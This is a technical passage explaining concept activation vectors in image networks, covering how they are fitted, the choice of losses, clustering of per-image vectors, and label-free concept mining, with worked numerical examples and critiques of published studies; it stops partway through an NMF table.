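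The FastCAV paper justifies the method by its similarity to an SVM. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for correlations in the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every channel and uncorrelated between channels, there is nothing to correct, so LDA gives the same direction as FastCAV. An SVM gives the same result as LDA applied only to the support vectors, the images that determine the position of the boundary. In ResNet-50's last map, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones were support vectors.

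The condition about noise rules out the correlated noise in the worked example, so the argument shows that the methods agree in cases where the objection of Pahde and colleagues doesn't apply. Real layers fall somewhere between these cases and the worked example. In ResNet-50's last map, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.78 between FastCAV and SVM vectors. Random directions in this space typically have cosines within about 0.003 of zero, so the two methods clearly find related directions, but a cosine of 0.78 is still an angle of 39 degrees. Both kinds of vector were 98% accurate, so vectors can point in quite different directions and still be highly accurate.

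They also compared several methods on textures from the Broden dataset. These are the averages over five layers of ResNet-50:

| Method | What sets the direction | Seconds per vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | difference between the two means | 0.016 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | smallest squared error in predicting the label, with a penalty on large weights | 0.31 | 93% |
| SVM | widest gap between the two sets | 2.9 | 87% |
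| LDA | difference of means, corrected for correlated noise | 7.8 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | highest probability of the correct labels | 8.4 | 92% |

Accuracy varied by 11 to 20 percentage points (one standard deviation) within each method, so the small differences between methods mean little. LDA should handle correlated noise best, but it probably did poorly because it needs the covariance of every pair of activation values. For ResNet-50's last map, that is about 5 billion numbers to estimate from 120 images.

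FastCAV is fast because it adds up the activations only once. For 120 images with 100,352 values each, that takes about 12 million additions, while an exact SVM solver needs on the order of 1.4 billion operations. In a larger comparison of eight networks, FastCAV was 46 times faster than the SVM on average. The difference matters little for one vector, but some analyses need thousands. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked nearly 50 textures in four layers while a ResNet-50 was training, and fitted each vector against 100 different sets of random images, which makes almost 20,000 vectors for each pass through the training data. At the speeds in the table, fitting them would take about 16 hours with an SVM and 5 minutes with FastCAV.

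Ridge regression can produce either kind of direction, depending on how strong its penalty is. In the worked example, adding a penalty of strength k to the mean squared error gives weights proportional to (1 + k, −1). With no penalty, this is the noise-cancelling direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the true direction. The angle falls to 27 degrees with k = 1 and to 6 degrees with k = 9. In general, the direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. Researchers usually tune the penalty for accuracy, which may not give the best direction for moving activations.

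### Which vector to use

Classifier weights are the better choice for detecting a concept. They can cancel noise without harming detection, as long as they also cancel it in new images. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend classifier weights for this purpose, for example when a second model makes predictions from a set of concept scores. Ridge regression is a sensible starting point because it takes little compute and was among the most accurate methods in most of the networks that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested.

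FastCAV is often good enough for detection too. It was more accurate than the SVM in 44% of cases, less accurate in 37% and equal in the rest. But it can fail badly if the two means are close together compared with the spread of the images, as in the worked example. In one layer of a vision transformer, its accuracy was 55% and the SVM's was 95%. The two accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases, and the SVM did worse in most of these, so both are worth testing on new images.

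The difference of means is the better default for moving activations along a concept, because it estimates how activations change when the concept is present. Its main weakness is that it also includes differences between the two sets that are unrelated to the concept. The best data are pairs of images that are identical except for the concept, such as the same image with and without a timestamp. Where such pairs are impossible, the negatives should at least match the positives in subject and style. Neither kind of vector will work well if the concept occupies a curved or scattered region of the feature space.

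The vector's length is also useful, because adding the full difference m₊ − m₋ to an activation moves it as far as the average negative is from the average positive. Rescaling the vector to length 1 discards that distance, so researchers who want to simulate adding a concept should keep the original length. With a 1D vector, they also have to decide where to add it. Adding it at every position simulates an image with the concept everywhere, which is reasonable for a texture but not for a head.

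## Fitting a concept vector from marked image regions

Classifying each activation pixel separately avoids the mixing of positions that limits whole-image vectors. This requires concept masks, which take longer to make than yes-or-no labels, but the resulting vector can also show where the concept appears in a new image.

### Matching single channels to masks

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues test every channel on its own, without any training:

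1. Run the Broden images through the network and find the cut-off that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's grid for each image to the size of the concept mask, and mark the area above the cut-off.
3. Add up the overlap between the marked areas and the concept masks over all images, and divide it by the total area that either of them covers. This gives one IoU for the whole dataset.
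4. Repeat this for every concept, and label the channel with the best match if its IoU exceeds 0.04.

The strict cut-off partly explains why 0.04 is enough. If a concept covers 5% of the total image area and a channel marks only 0.5% of that total, its IoU can't exceed about 0.1, even if every mark is correct.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 images that most strongly activated each channel of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The researchers considered only channels that people had found meaningful. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but 37% of the automatic ones, probably because Broden has few suitable names for simple patterns.

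The raters saw only the strongest activations, so the test provides little information about ordinary images. Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU for each image separately and found that even the best channel for "dog" or "train" scored 0 on many images, often because no activation exceeded the cut-off.

### Learning one weight per channel

Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi's method, keeps the cut-offs but combines the channels. At each position, it sets a channel's value to 1 if the value exceeds the cut-off and to 0 otherwise. It then sums these numbers using learned weights.

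In AlexNet's first layer, the learned weights located 91.6% of concepts at least as well as the best single channel. This share fell steadily with depth, to 75.7% in the fifth layer. On average, the learned weights scored two to four times as high as the best single channel in networks trained on human labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that networks trained without human labels spread concepts over more channels.

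To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and refitted those weights. Most categories needed about 50 of the 256 channels to tell whether an image contains a concept, and scenes needed about 15. For locating parts and materials, the peak at 8 channels reported earlier may be too low. Performance fell when more channels were added, but a perfect fit would do no worse with extra channels because it could set their weights to 0. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable training, so a better fitting method might make use of more channels.

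Net2Vec learns to locate a concept only from images that contain it, so its negative examples are the areas around the concept, and a vector for "dog" rarely has to separate dogs from cats. This may partly explain why these vectors for "dog" and "cat" were so similar, whereas among vectors fitted to whole images, with dog-free images as negatives, "dog" was closest to "muzzle". Net2Vec's IoU scores also come only from images with the concept, so they don't count false positives in other images. A vector intended as a detector therefore also needs testing on images without the concept.

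Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors. The nearest concept to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", which makes sense, but the cosine was only 0.17. The closest of 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.19, so this match is suggestive at most. "Tree" minus "wood" gave "plant" with a more convincing cosine of 0.36.

### From activations to a mask

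Later studies often skip the cut-offs and use the activations directly, as in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025). The model then computes w · a + b at every position. This is the same operation as a 1 × 1 convolution, a convolutional filter that covers one position and all channels. Developers can therefore attach a concept vector to a finished network as an extra output with very little added computation. Schwalbe also describes a variant with larger windows, which gives the model more context.

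The made-up layer with two channels shows the steps. With w = (1, 1) and b = −5, the scores are:

| Position | Content | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | head | (3, 3) | 1 |
| Top right | wheel | (3, 0) | −2 |
| Bottom left | leaf | (0, 3) | −2 |
| Bottom right | background | (0, 0) | −5 |

Suppose that the image has 4 × 4 pixels and the head fills the four at the top left. The 2 × 2 scores have to be enlarged to match, usually by bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring values. The second pixel in the top row, for example, gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns each score into a number between 0 and 1:

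| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Row 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Row 3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Row 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Three pixels score above 0.5, and all three belong to the head. The fourth head pixel scores 0.38 because its neighbours lower its score. The IoU is therefore 3 / 4 = 0.75, although the vector classified all four activation pixels correctly. Coarse maps limit the IoU in real networks too. Fong and Vedaldi attribute GoogLeNet's poor result to its 7 × 7 map, since an earlier layer of the same network with 14 × 14 positions did better than the last convolutional layer of VGG16.

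### The loss

A fit needs a loss, a number that shrinks as the predicted mask M approaches the true mask L, which is 1 inside the concept and 0 outside. Net2Vec uses

loss = −Σ [α M L + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − L)]

where the sum runs over all pixels and α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. For a concept that covers 5%, α is 0.95, so a concept pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. Without this weighting, an empty mask would achieve 95% of the best possible result. With it, an empty mask achieves half, and so does a mask that covers the whole image.

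The loss needs the minus sign because the expression in brackets grows as the masks agree. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) uses the same loss to fit a separate vector to each image, but its printed equation lacks the minus sign. Minimizing the loss as printed would produce a vector that marks everything except the concept. The omission is probably a misprint, since the paper's vectors mark the right regions.

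Fong and Vedaldi call their loss a cross-entropy, but a true cross-entropy contains logarithms:

loss = −Σ [α L log M + (1 − α)(1 − L) log(1 − M)]

This version is convex in the weights of a linear model, so any minimum the fit finds is the best one. The original loss isn't convex, because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. For a concept pixel with a score of −5, which is badly wrong, a small increase in the score reduces the original loss by 0.007 times that increase, leaving α aside, and the cross-entropy by 0.993 times, about 150 times as much. The original loss therefore barely changes as the scores of the worst pixels improve, and the fit can stall. Mikriukov and colleagues reduced the problem by starting with all weights at zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

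Another option is the Dice loss:

loss = 1 − 2 Σ M L / (Σ M + Σ L)

For masks of zeros and ones, the fraction is the F1 score. Correctly predicted background doesn't affect it, so rare concepts need no special weight. This loss isn't convex either, but in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) found it more stable than a loss based on IoU. They combined it with a class-balanced cross-entropy at a ratio of 5 to 1.

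Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, compared three losses on Mask R-CNN, an object detector. The table gives averages over five body parts. The calibration error is the largest gap between the predicted confidence and how often the prediction was right.

| Loss | IoU at a cut-off of 0.5 | IoU at the best cut-off | Calibration error |
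|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Dice | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Class-balanced cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The weight α explains much of the poor result in the last row. If a pixel belongs to the concept with probability q, plain cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts q. The weighted version is lowest when the model predicts α q / (α q + (1 − α)(1 − q)). With α = 0.95, a pixel with a 5% chance of belonging to the concept gets a prediction of 0.5, so the usual cut-off marks far too many pixels. The distortion is smaller for concepts that fill more of the image, such as the whole objects for which Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues used the weighted version. For small parts, plain cross-entropy with a tuned cut-off or the Dice loss seems safer.

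### Why a few images can be enough

Every activation pixel is a training example. In the study of background bias, Schwalbe and colleagues point out that a map of 16 × 16 positions provides 256 examples, while their vectors typically have at most 500 weights. Ten images therefore give 2,560 examples, about five per weight. The study enlarged the maps to 80 × 80 before training, which adds points but no new information.

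However, neighbouring activation pixels are not independent, because they describe overlapping patches of the same object in the same light. Ten images of a fox still show only about ten foxes, so the number of different scenes and objects is a better guide to whether there is enough data than the number of activation pixels. AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 × 13 positions and 256 channels, so ten images give 1,690 activation pixels, or more than six per weight. Yet in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, most of the concepts on which the learned weights overfitted had between 10 and 100 training images. The ratio of activation pixels to weights is also much lower in some layers. ResNet-50's last map has 49 positions and 2,048 channels, so it takes 42 images to get even one activation pixel per weight.

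### Checking rules with concept masks

Masks show where concepts are, so researchers can use them to check rules about how concepts should be arranged. Rabold and colleagues made collages of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their usual places or mixed up, and trained three CNNs to tell them apart. They fitted vectors for the three facial features and reduced each predicted mask to the centre of its largest region, or the centres of its two largest regions for the eyes. A program then searched for logical rules that separated the images each network accepted from those it rejected. The rule for VGG16 was that a face has a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose.

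The rules matched the networks' decisions on 99.05% to 99.75% of 1,998 test images. The masks were rough, with IoUs as low as about 0.23, but good enough to find a centre. The high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three networks were more than 99% accurate. Any correct description of the dataset would agree with them almost as often, whether or not the networks used noses and mouths to decide.

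Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid instead wrote the rule themselves and looked for violations. Their main example was that body parts belong to a person. If a detector's inner layers show an arm where its output shows no person, it has probably missed someone. They used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If a is the confidence that a pixel shows a body part and b the confidence that it belongs to a person, one version of the rule has the truth value

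1 − a + a b

and the violation is a (1 − b). An arm at 0.9 with a person at 0.2 gives a violation of 0.72, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.36. Ordinary logic with a cut-off of 0.5 would treat these two cases as equally bad.

Tests of the rule used Mask R-CNN and a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1. A pixel where the detector had missed a person received a higher violation score than another pixel about 83% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 85% for EfficientDet. For whole images, the figures were only 63% and 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fuzzy logic improved on ordinary logic by one or two percentage points. The rule is too weak to catch most errors reliably, but it can help people choose images to inspect. In the images with the worst violations, EfficientDet had missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. A high score can also come from an inaccurate concept vector, since the IoUs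 for body parts in Mask R-CNN ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed actively searching for rule violations. Their method makes small changes to an image until the network breaks a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". It uses one output per concept for the whole image, so it needs no masks but can't check where the concepts are in the image. A successful change may also only make the concept vector's output wrong, which Dankworth and Schwalbe expect to be easier than disrupting the network's logic.

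The experiments followed a year later in *Attack logics, not outputs*, where Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) pasted small coloured rectangles into photographs of traffic signs, so that networks could recognize the class from the rectangle. They then retrained the networks on altered images. Retraining on images altered to break the rules raised the F1 score of a small ResNet from 0.30 to 0.88. Ordinary attack images, which are altered only to change the predicted class, raised it to 0.86, as did images altered to satisfy the rules better. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on altered images of any kind.

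Dankworth and colleagues also warn against measuring sound reasoning by the share of satisfied rules. An "if … then" rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false, so a network in which the vectors never detect "red" or "octagonal" would always satisfy the stop-sign rule. Similarly, the body-part rule is satisfied at every pixel without a body part, which is why both detectors scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on average over the test images. Researchers who report such scores should also report how often the rule's condition was true.

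## When one vector per concept is not enough

A single concept vector works well if all examples of a concept differ from everything else in roughly the same direction. But a network may represent near and distant cars so differently that one vector describes neither well. It may also represent some trucks much like buses, so that no boundary separates the two concepts cleanly. Researchers can replace the flat boundary with a curved one, or fit many vectors per concept and study how they spread out.

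### Curved boundaries

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain the problem with a network that recognizes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose that a layer with two channels places the four animals at the corners of a square:

| Animal | Striped | Activation | Concept density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | yes | (2, 2) | 0.48 |
| Zebra | yes | (0, 0) | 0.48 |
| Lion | no | (2, 0) | −0.48 |
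| Cow | no | (0, 2) | −0.48 |

A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the next layer can easily recognize each animal. But no straight line separates the tiger and zebra from the lion and cow. For any choice of weights, the scores of the tiger and zebra add up to the same total as those of the lion and cow, so the first two can't both be positive while the other two are negative. The difference of means also fails, because both pairs average (1, 1).

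Crabbé and van der Schaar instead measure whether an activation lies closer to the positive examples or to the negative ones:

density(a) = mean of k(a, p) over the positives p − mean of k(a, n) over the negatives n

k(a, a′) = exp(−γ² |a − a′|²)

The function k is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by γ. The last column of the table uses γ = 1. The concept activation region is the part of the feature space where the density is positive, and it can consist of several separate pieces. Computing the density requires comparing each new image with every example, so in practice an SVM with the same function k replaces the density, because it compares the image only with the support vectors.

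They tested the method on three CNNs, one that classified handwritten digits, one heartbeats and one 200 species of bird. Each boundary was fitted to 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it. The curved boundaries were more accurate on new examples than flat ones, especially in the last layers. In the bird network's second-to-last layer, the curved boundaries averaged 93% accuracy over 112 concepts.

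However, the concepts in these tests were closely tied to the classes. For instance, all birds of a species were labelled as having the same wing colour, so each concept was effectively a list of species. If a network separates the species, a flexible classifier can pick out any list of them, even an arbitrary one. In the square above, a curved boundary can pick out "tiger or zebra", but it can pick out "tiger or cow" just as well, so the grouping of the striped animals comes from the classifier rather than the network. Repeating the test with random lists of species would show how much of the accuracy comes from the network.

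Crabbé and van der Schaar also score how strongly a class is linked to a concept by the share of the class's images that fall inside the concept's region. This score's correlation with the true share of images showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV's score. The comparison favours the regions because TCAV's score measures how a class's output responds to a step along the concept vector, which need not match how often the concept occurs. Any accurate concept detector would do well on this test, even if the network ignored the concept.

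Later evidence suggests that flat boundaries are often good enough. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared linear and curved classifiers on the final layers of three large vision transformers, usually with 500 positives and 500 negatives. On photographs of faces and of skin lesions, linear SVMs and logistic regression separated the concepts about as well as the curved classifiers did. These networks are much larger than those of 2022 and learned from broader data, so the result doesn't rule out that curved classifiers help in a CNN's middle layers. Fitting both kinds of classifier and comparing them on new images is an easy way to check.

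A curved boundary also has no single direction to move along. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest using the direction in which the density rises fastest, but that direction depends on the starting point. In the square, it is (1, 1) at the point (1.5, 1.5), near the tiger, and (−1, −1) at (0.5, 0.5), near the zebra. The lion is equally far from both striped animals, so the direction from it points between them, straight at the cow. A short step from the lion raises the density, but a long one ends at the cow, which also has no stripes.

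Other methods still use directions but allow several per concept. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) represents each concept in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by a small set of vectors. Any combination of them with non-negative weights counts as the concept. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses networks trained with concept labels and splits concepts into variants by clustering examples. It clusters examples with the concept separately from those without it, so the absence of a concept can also have variants.

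### One vector per image

In *Local Concept Embeddings*, Mikriukov and colleagues fit a separate vector to every image, called a local concept embedding (LoCE):

1. Take one image and its concept mask, and compute the layer's activation map.
2. Start with a vector of zeros, one for each channel.
3. Use the vector to predict a mask of 100 × 100 positions, as in the previous section.
4. Compare the prediction with the true mask, using the Net2Vec loss, and adjust the vector. Repeat this for 50 training steps.

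They chose single images because larger samples hide rare variants. Suppose 10 of 100 car images show distant cars. If researchers draw 10 of the 100 at random, the chance that at least 7 show distant cars is less than one in a million. Vectors fitted to random subsets will therefore almost always describe the common variants.

Starting the weights at 0, as in step 2, can prevent failed fits. In a test on 950 images, Mikriukov and colleagues counted a fit as failed if its IoU was 0. In one YOLOv5 layer, 73% of fits failed when all weights started at 1, and 22% when they started at 0. With weights starting at 0, between 0.1% and 5.3% of fits failed in the other CNN layers. Many of the failures probably involve small objects, whose masks can vanish when shrunk to 100 × 100. With 200 × 200 positions, the failure rate in the worst YOLOv5 layer fell to 6.5%. Other causes include wrong labels and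 fits that get stuck.

Researchers should remove failed fits before looking for clusters. Otherwise, a group of vectors that failed on small objects could be mistaken for a variant of the concept, such as "distant car".

### Clustering the vectors

The main clustering method is Ward linkage, which starts with every vector as its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared distances between vectors and their cluster means. For clusters of n and m vectors, the increase is

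n m / (n + m) × (distance between the two means)²

The result is a tree, which researchers can cut at a chosen height. For vectors from several concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues instead work down from the top, splitting each branch until more than 80% of its vectors belong to one concept or it holds less than 5% of all vectors. Each remaining branch is a cluster. Its mean serves as the concept vector for that variant of the concept and can be used to produce masks for new images.

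The second method first reduces the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as several overlapping ovals. A statistical criterion that penalizes extra ovals determines how many to use. The plots are easier to read than a tree, but reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances. The mixture may also need several ovals to cover one curved group of points, so the number of ovals is not a count of variants.

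Both methods as used here depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. If a vector separates the object from the background perfectly, making it longer still lowers the loss, so its length partly depends on when training stopped. Mikriukov and colleagues mention cosine distance as an alternative for the tree. A variant is more credible if it appears with both distances.

### Purity, separation and outliers

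Cluster purity is the share of a cluster's vectors that belong to its most common concept. Suppose that ten vectors, for four cars, three buses and three trucks, form three clusters:

| Cluster | Cars | Buses | Trucks | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 / 3 = 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |

The overall purity is (3 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.8. It would be 0.4 if all ten vectors were in one cluster, and 1 if each vector had its own cluster. Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, so a purity score means little unless the number of clusters is also given.

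The separation index needs no clustering:

separation = shortest distance to a vector of another concept / mean distance between vectors of the same concept

For example, take three car vectors at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and two truck vectors at 4 and 6. The shortest distance between a car and a truck is 2 and the mean distance between cars is 4/3, so the separation of "car" is 2 / (4/3) = 1.5. A version for pairs of concepts divides the shortest distance by the largest distance between any two of the five vectors, which gives 2 / 6 = 0.33.

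Both versions depend on a single closest pair. If someone has labelled one car as a truck and its vector lies at position 2, both scores drop to 0. Concepts with many images also tend to score lower, because more vectors mean more chances of a close pair. In an appendix, Mikriukov and colleagues describe a less fragile measure, an overlap ratio. It is the share of a concept's vectors that are closer to some vector of the other concept than to any other vector of their own concept. In the example, the wrong label raises the overlap for "car" from 0 to only 1 / 3.

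One way to find outliers is to add up the distances from each vector to all others of the same concept and inspect the images with the largest totals. But this can make a rare variant of the concept look like a set of errors. If the vectors for eight nearby cars lie at position 0 and those for two faraway cars lie at position 10, the total is 20 for each nearby car and 80 for each faraway one, even though the vectors for the faraway cars form a tight cluster.

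### What the vectors revealed in six networks

Mikriukov and colleagues applied the method to three CNNs (YOLOv5, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet) and three networks with transformer layers (DETR, ViT and SWIN). For the transformers, they rearranged the vectors for image patches into a grid that resembles an activation map. They used 3,212 masks of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, 2,147 masks from Pascal VOC, and 165 images of capybaras, an animal that none of the networks had seen in training.

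The table gives the mean IoU on MS COCO in one deep layer of each network:

| Network | Net2Vec | Mean of all local vectors | Best-matching cluster mean | Local vector on its own image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| EfficientNet | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DETR | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| ViT | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
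| SWIN | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

In all 17 layers tested, the mean of all local vectors did worse than Net2Vec, which fits one vector to all images at once. The best-matching cluster means beat Net2Vec in 13 of the 17, including all nine CNN layers. This fits the idea that concepts have variants, but choosing the best of several vectors is an advantage in itself, so means of random groups of the same sizes would be a useful comparison. Someone with a new image would also have to choose a vector without knowing the true mask.

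The last column doesn't test generalization, because each vector was fitted to the image on which it was scored. Its scores should therefore be at least as high as those in the other columns, but in some last layers they aren't. For animals in EfficientNet's last tested layer, local vectors scored 0.58 and Net2Vec 0.64. Either the 50 training steps didn't find the best vector, or minimizing the loss doesn't maximize IoU.

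Local vectors for the same concept tended to lie close together. Mikriukov and colleagues ranked the nearest neighbours of each vector and measured the average precision among the first five, which is 1 if all five share that vector's concept. The best layer scored 0.73 in DETR, 0.70 in SWIN and 0.65 in YOLOv5, but only 0.40 in MobileNetV3. The best layer was the last one in the classifiers but an earlier one in the two detectors. DETR's score, for example, fell from 0.73 in its second encoder block to 0.39 in its sixth.

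Purity was highest in SWIN's last layer, at 0.61 on MS COCO and 0.72 on Pascal. It was higher on Pascal in almost every layer, which the researchers attribute to its simpler images. But the Pascal vectors also formed more clusters, about 24 to 28 compared with 17 to 21 on MS COCO, which alone would raise purity somewhat.

Cars, trucks and buses were hard to tell apart in every network. Their separation ranged from 0.04 to 0.15, compared with 0.36 to 0.78 for zebras. Mikriukov and colleagues inspected the mixed clusters and found that MS COCO sometimes labels the same vehicle as both a car and a truck, and that its "truck" label covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers. Labeling a vehicle twice produces nearly identical vectors with different labels, whatever the network has learned, so the labels may cause much of the confusion.

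Overlap between the local vectors of two concepts doesn't prove that a network can't distinguish the concepts. Each local vector only has to separate an object from its background. A vector for a bus and one for a truck can both rely on features shared by all large vehicles, even if the layer has other features that separate the two. Training a classifier to distinguish bus activations from truck activations would show whether the layer has such features.

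Capybaras had a separation of 0.35 to 0.74, which is high for an animal the networks were not trained on. But their images come from a different collection and are mostly close-ups, so the vectors may partly separate styles of photograph rather than animals.

The outliers included a capybara mask with only an outline, a "person" image that showed just a hand, and blurred photographs of cats. Such a list is useful for finding bad labels. Mikriukov and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the networks also make more mistakes on these images.

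### Variants or scenes?

The concept "car" had the clearest variants. In YOLOv5 and DETR, its clusters corresponded to near, mid-distance and distant cars, while the four classifiers had only the first two. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, where most photographs show one large object. However, they chose by hand where to cut the clustering tree, so the number of variants partly reflects that choice. Distance also affects the fit directly, because the loss gives object pixels more weight when the object is small. Cropping the images so that every car fills the same share of the picture would show whether the clusters remain.

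The vectors for "person" formed clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. These clusters could reflect differences in how the network represents people, such as by pose or clothes, but they could also reflect differences in the background. A vector fitted to one image describes what distinguishes the object from that image's background, so a different background can change the vector even if the object stays the same.

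The made-up layer from earlier sections, with a head at (3, 3), a wheel at (3, 0), a leaf at (0, 3) and background at (0, 0), shows how large this effect can be. Local vectors have no constant b, so a position counts as "head" if its score is above zero:

| Image contains | Vector that isolates the head | Score of the head | Score of the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, wheel, background | (−1, 2) | 3 | −3 |
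| head, leaf, background | (2, −1) | 3 | −3 |

The heads are identical, but the cosine similarity of the two vectors is −0.8. A clustering algorithm would separate them as if they were two variants of "head", although the images differ only in what surrounds the head. The first vector would also give a leaf a score of 6, twice the head's score, so a single local vector shouldn't be used as a detector for other images.

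Real searches show the same dependence on context. When Mikriukov and colleagues looked for the nearest neighbours of a cat beside a monitor, they mostly found other cats beside monitors or laptops. In some networks, "boat" and "elephant" had low separation, apparently because both often appear near water. This dependence on context helps in finding similar scenes and can reveal that a network relies on the background, but it is a problem if the aim is to discover variants of the object itself.

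Mikriukov and colleagues propose pasting each object onto many random backgrounds and fitting one vector to all the resulting images. The vector would then have to rely on features that distinguish the object in any setting, but the images would look unnatural. An easier check is to test a cluster's mean vector on new images that break the link between object and scene, such as a tennis player in a street and a pedestrian on a tennis court. If the vector detects the pedestrian on the court but misses the player in the street, the cluster groups images by scene.

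## Mining concepts without labels

All the concept vectors described so far depend on someone choosing a concept and labelling examples of it. In mining, researchers first look for directions that recur in unlabelled activations, then name them. Most mining methods return roughly as many directions as the researcher asks for, whether or not a person can make sense of them.

### Clustering image segments

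Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which looks for the concepts of one class at a time. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, a widely used CNN:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. Large segments can capture objects, and small ones textures. This gives about 7,250 segments.
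2. Bring each segment to the network's input size, fill the empty area with grey, and record the activations of a late layer.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
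5. Rank the remaining clusters by their TCAV score, the share of the class's images for which the class output rises when activations move towards the concept.

Thirty people had to spot the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with hand-labelled concepts from Broden, so the clusters were visually coherent. Surprisingly, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. In another test, they pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, so the concepts were enough for those classes even without a sensible arrangement.

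ACE sometimes splits what people would consider one concept. For one class it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts. The grey filling makes the segments look unlike the network's training images. ACE also throws away many segments and reduces the rest to cluster membership, which makes it hard to tell how much of the network's information the concepts preserve.

### Factorising the activations

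Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, addressed this with ICE, which replaces clustering with a factorisation that can be reversed. ICE stacks the activation pixels of many images into a matrix A, with one row per activation pixel and one column per channel. For ResNet-50's last map, 100 images give 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns. The method then looks for two smaller matrices with

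A ≈ S P, where no entry of S or P is negative

and minimizes the sum of the squared entries of A − S P. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). If the researcher asks for k concepts, P has k rows, and each row is a concept vector. S has k columns, which hold the amount of each concept in each activation pixel. Putting a column's values back in their positions in the image gives a concept map.

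The made-up layer with two channels is small enough to factorise by hand. Its activation pixels are (3, 3) for the head, (3, 0) for the wheel, (0, 3) for the leaf and (0, 0) for the background. With k = 1, the usual procedure alternates between two steps. The first step holds the concept vector p fixed and computes the best score for each activation a, which is (a · p) / (p · p). The second step holds the scores fixed and computes the best p, which is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its score, divided by the sum of the squared scores.

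Starting from p = (1, 0), the scores of the head, wheel and leaf are 3, 3 and 0. The new vector is [3 × (3, 3) + 3 × (3, 0)] / 18 = (1, 0.5). This changes the scores to 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2, and the next vector is (0.89, 0.71). Further rounds bring it closer and closer to the diagonal (1, 1). The table shows this result along with solutions for two and three concepts:

| k | Concept vectors | Scores of head | Scores of wheel | Scores of leaf | Squared error |
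|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
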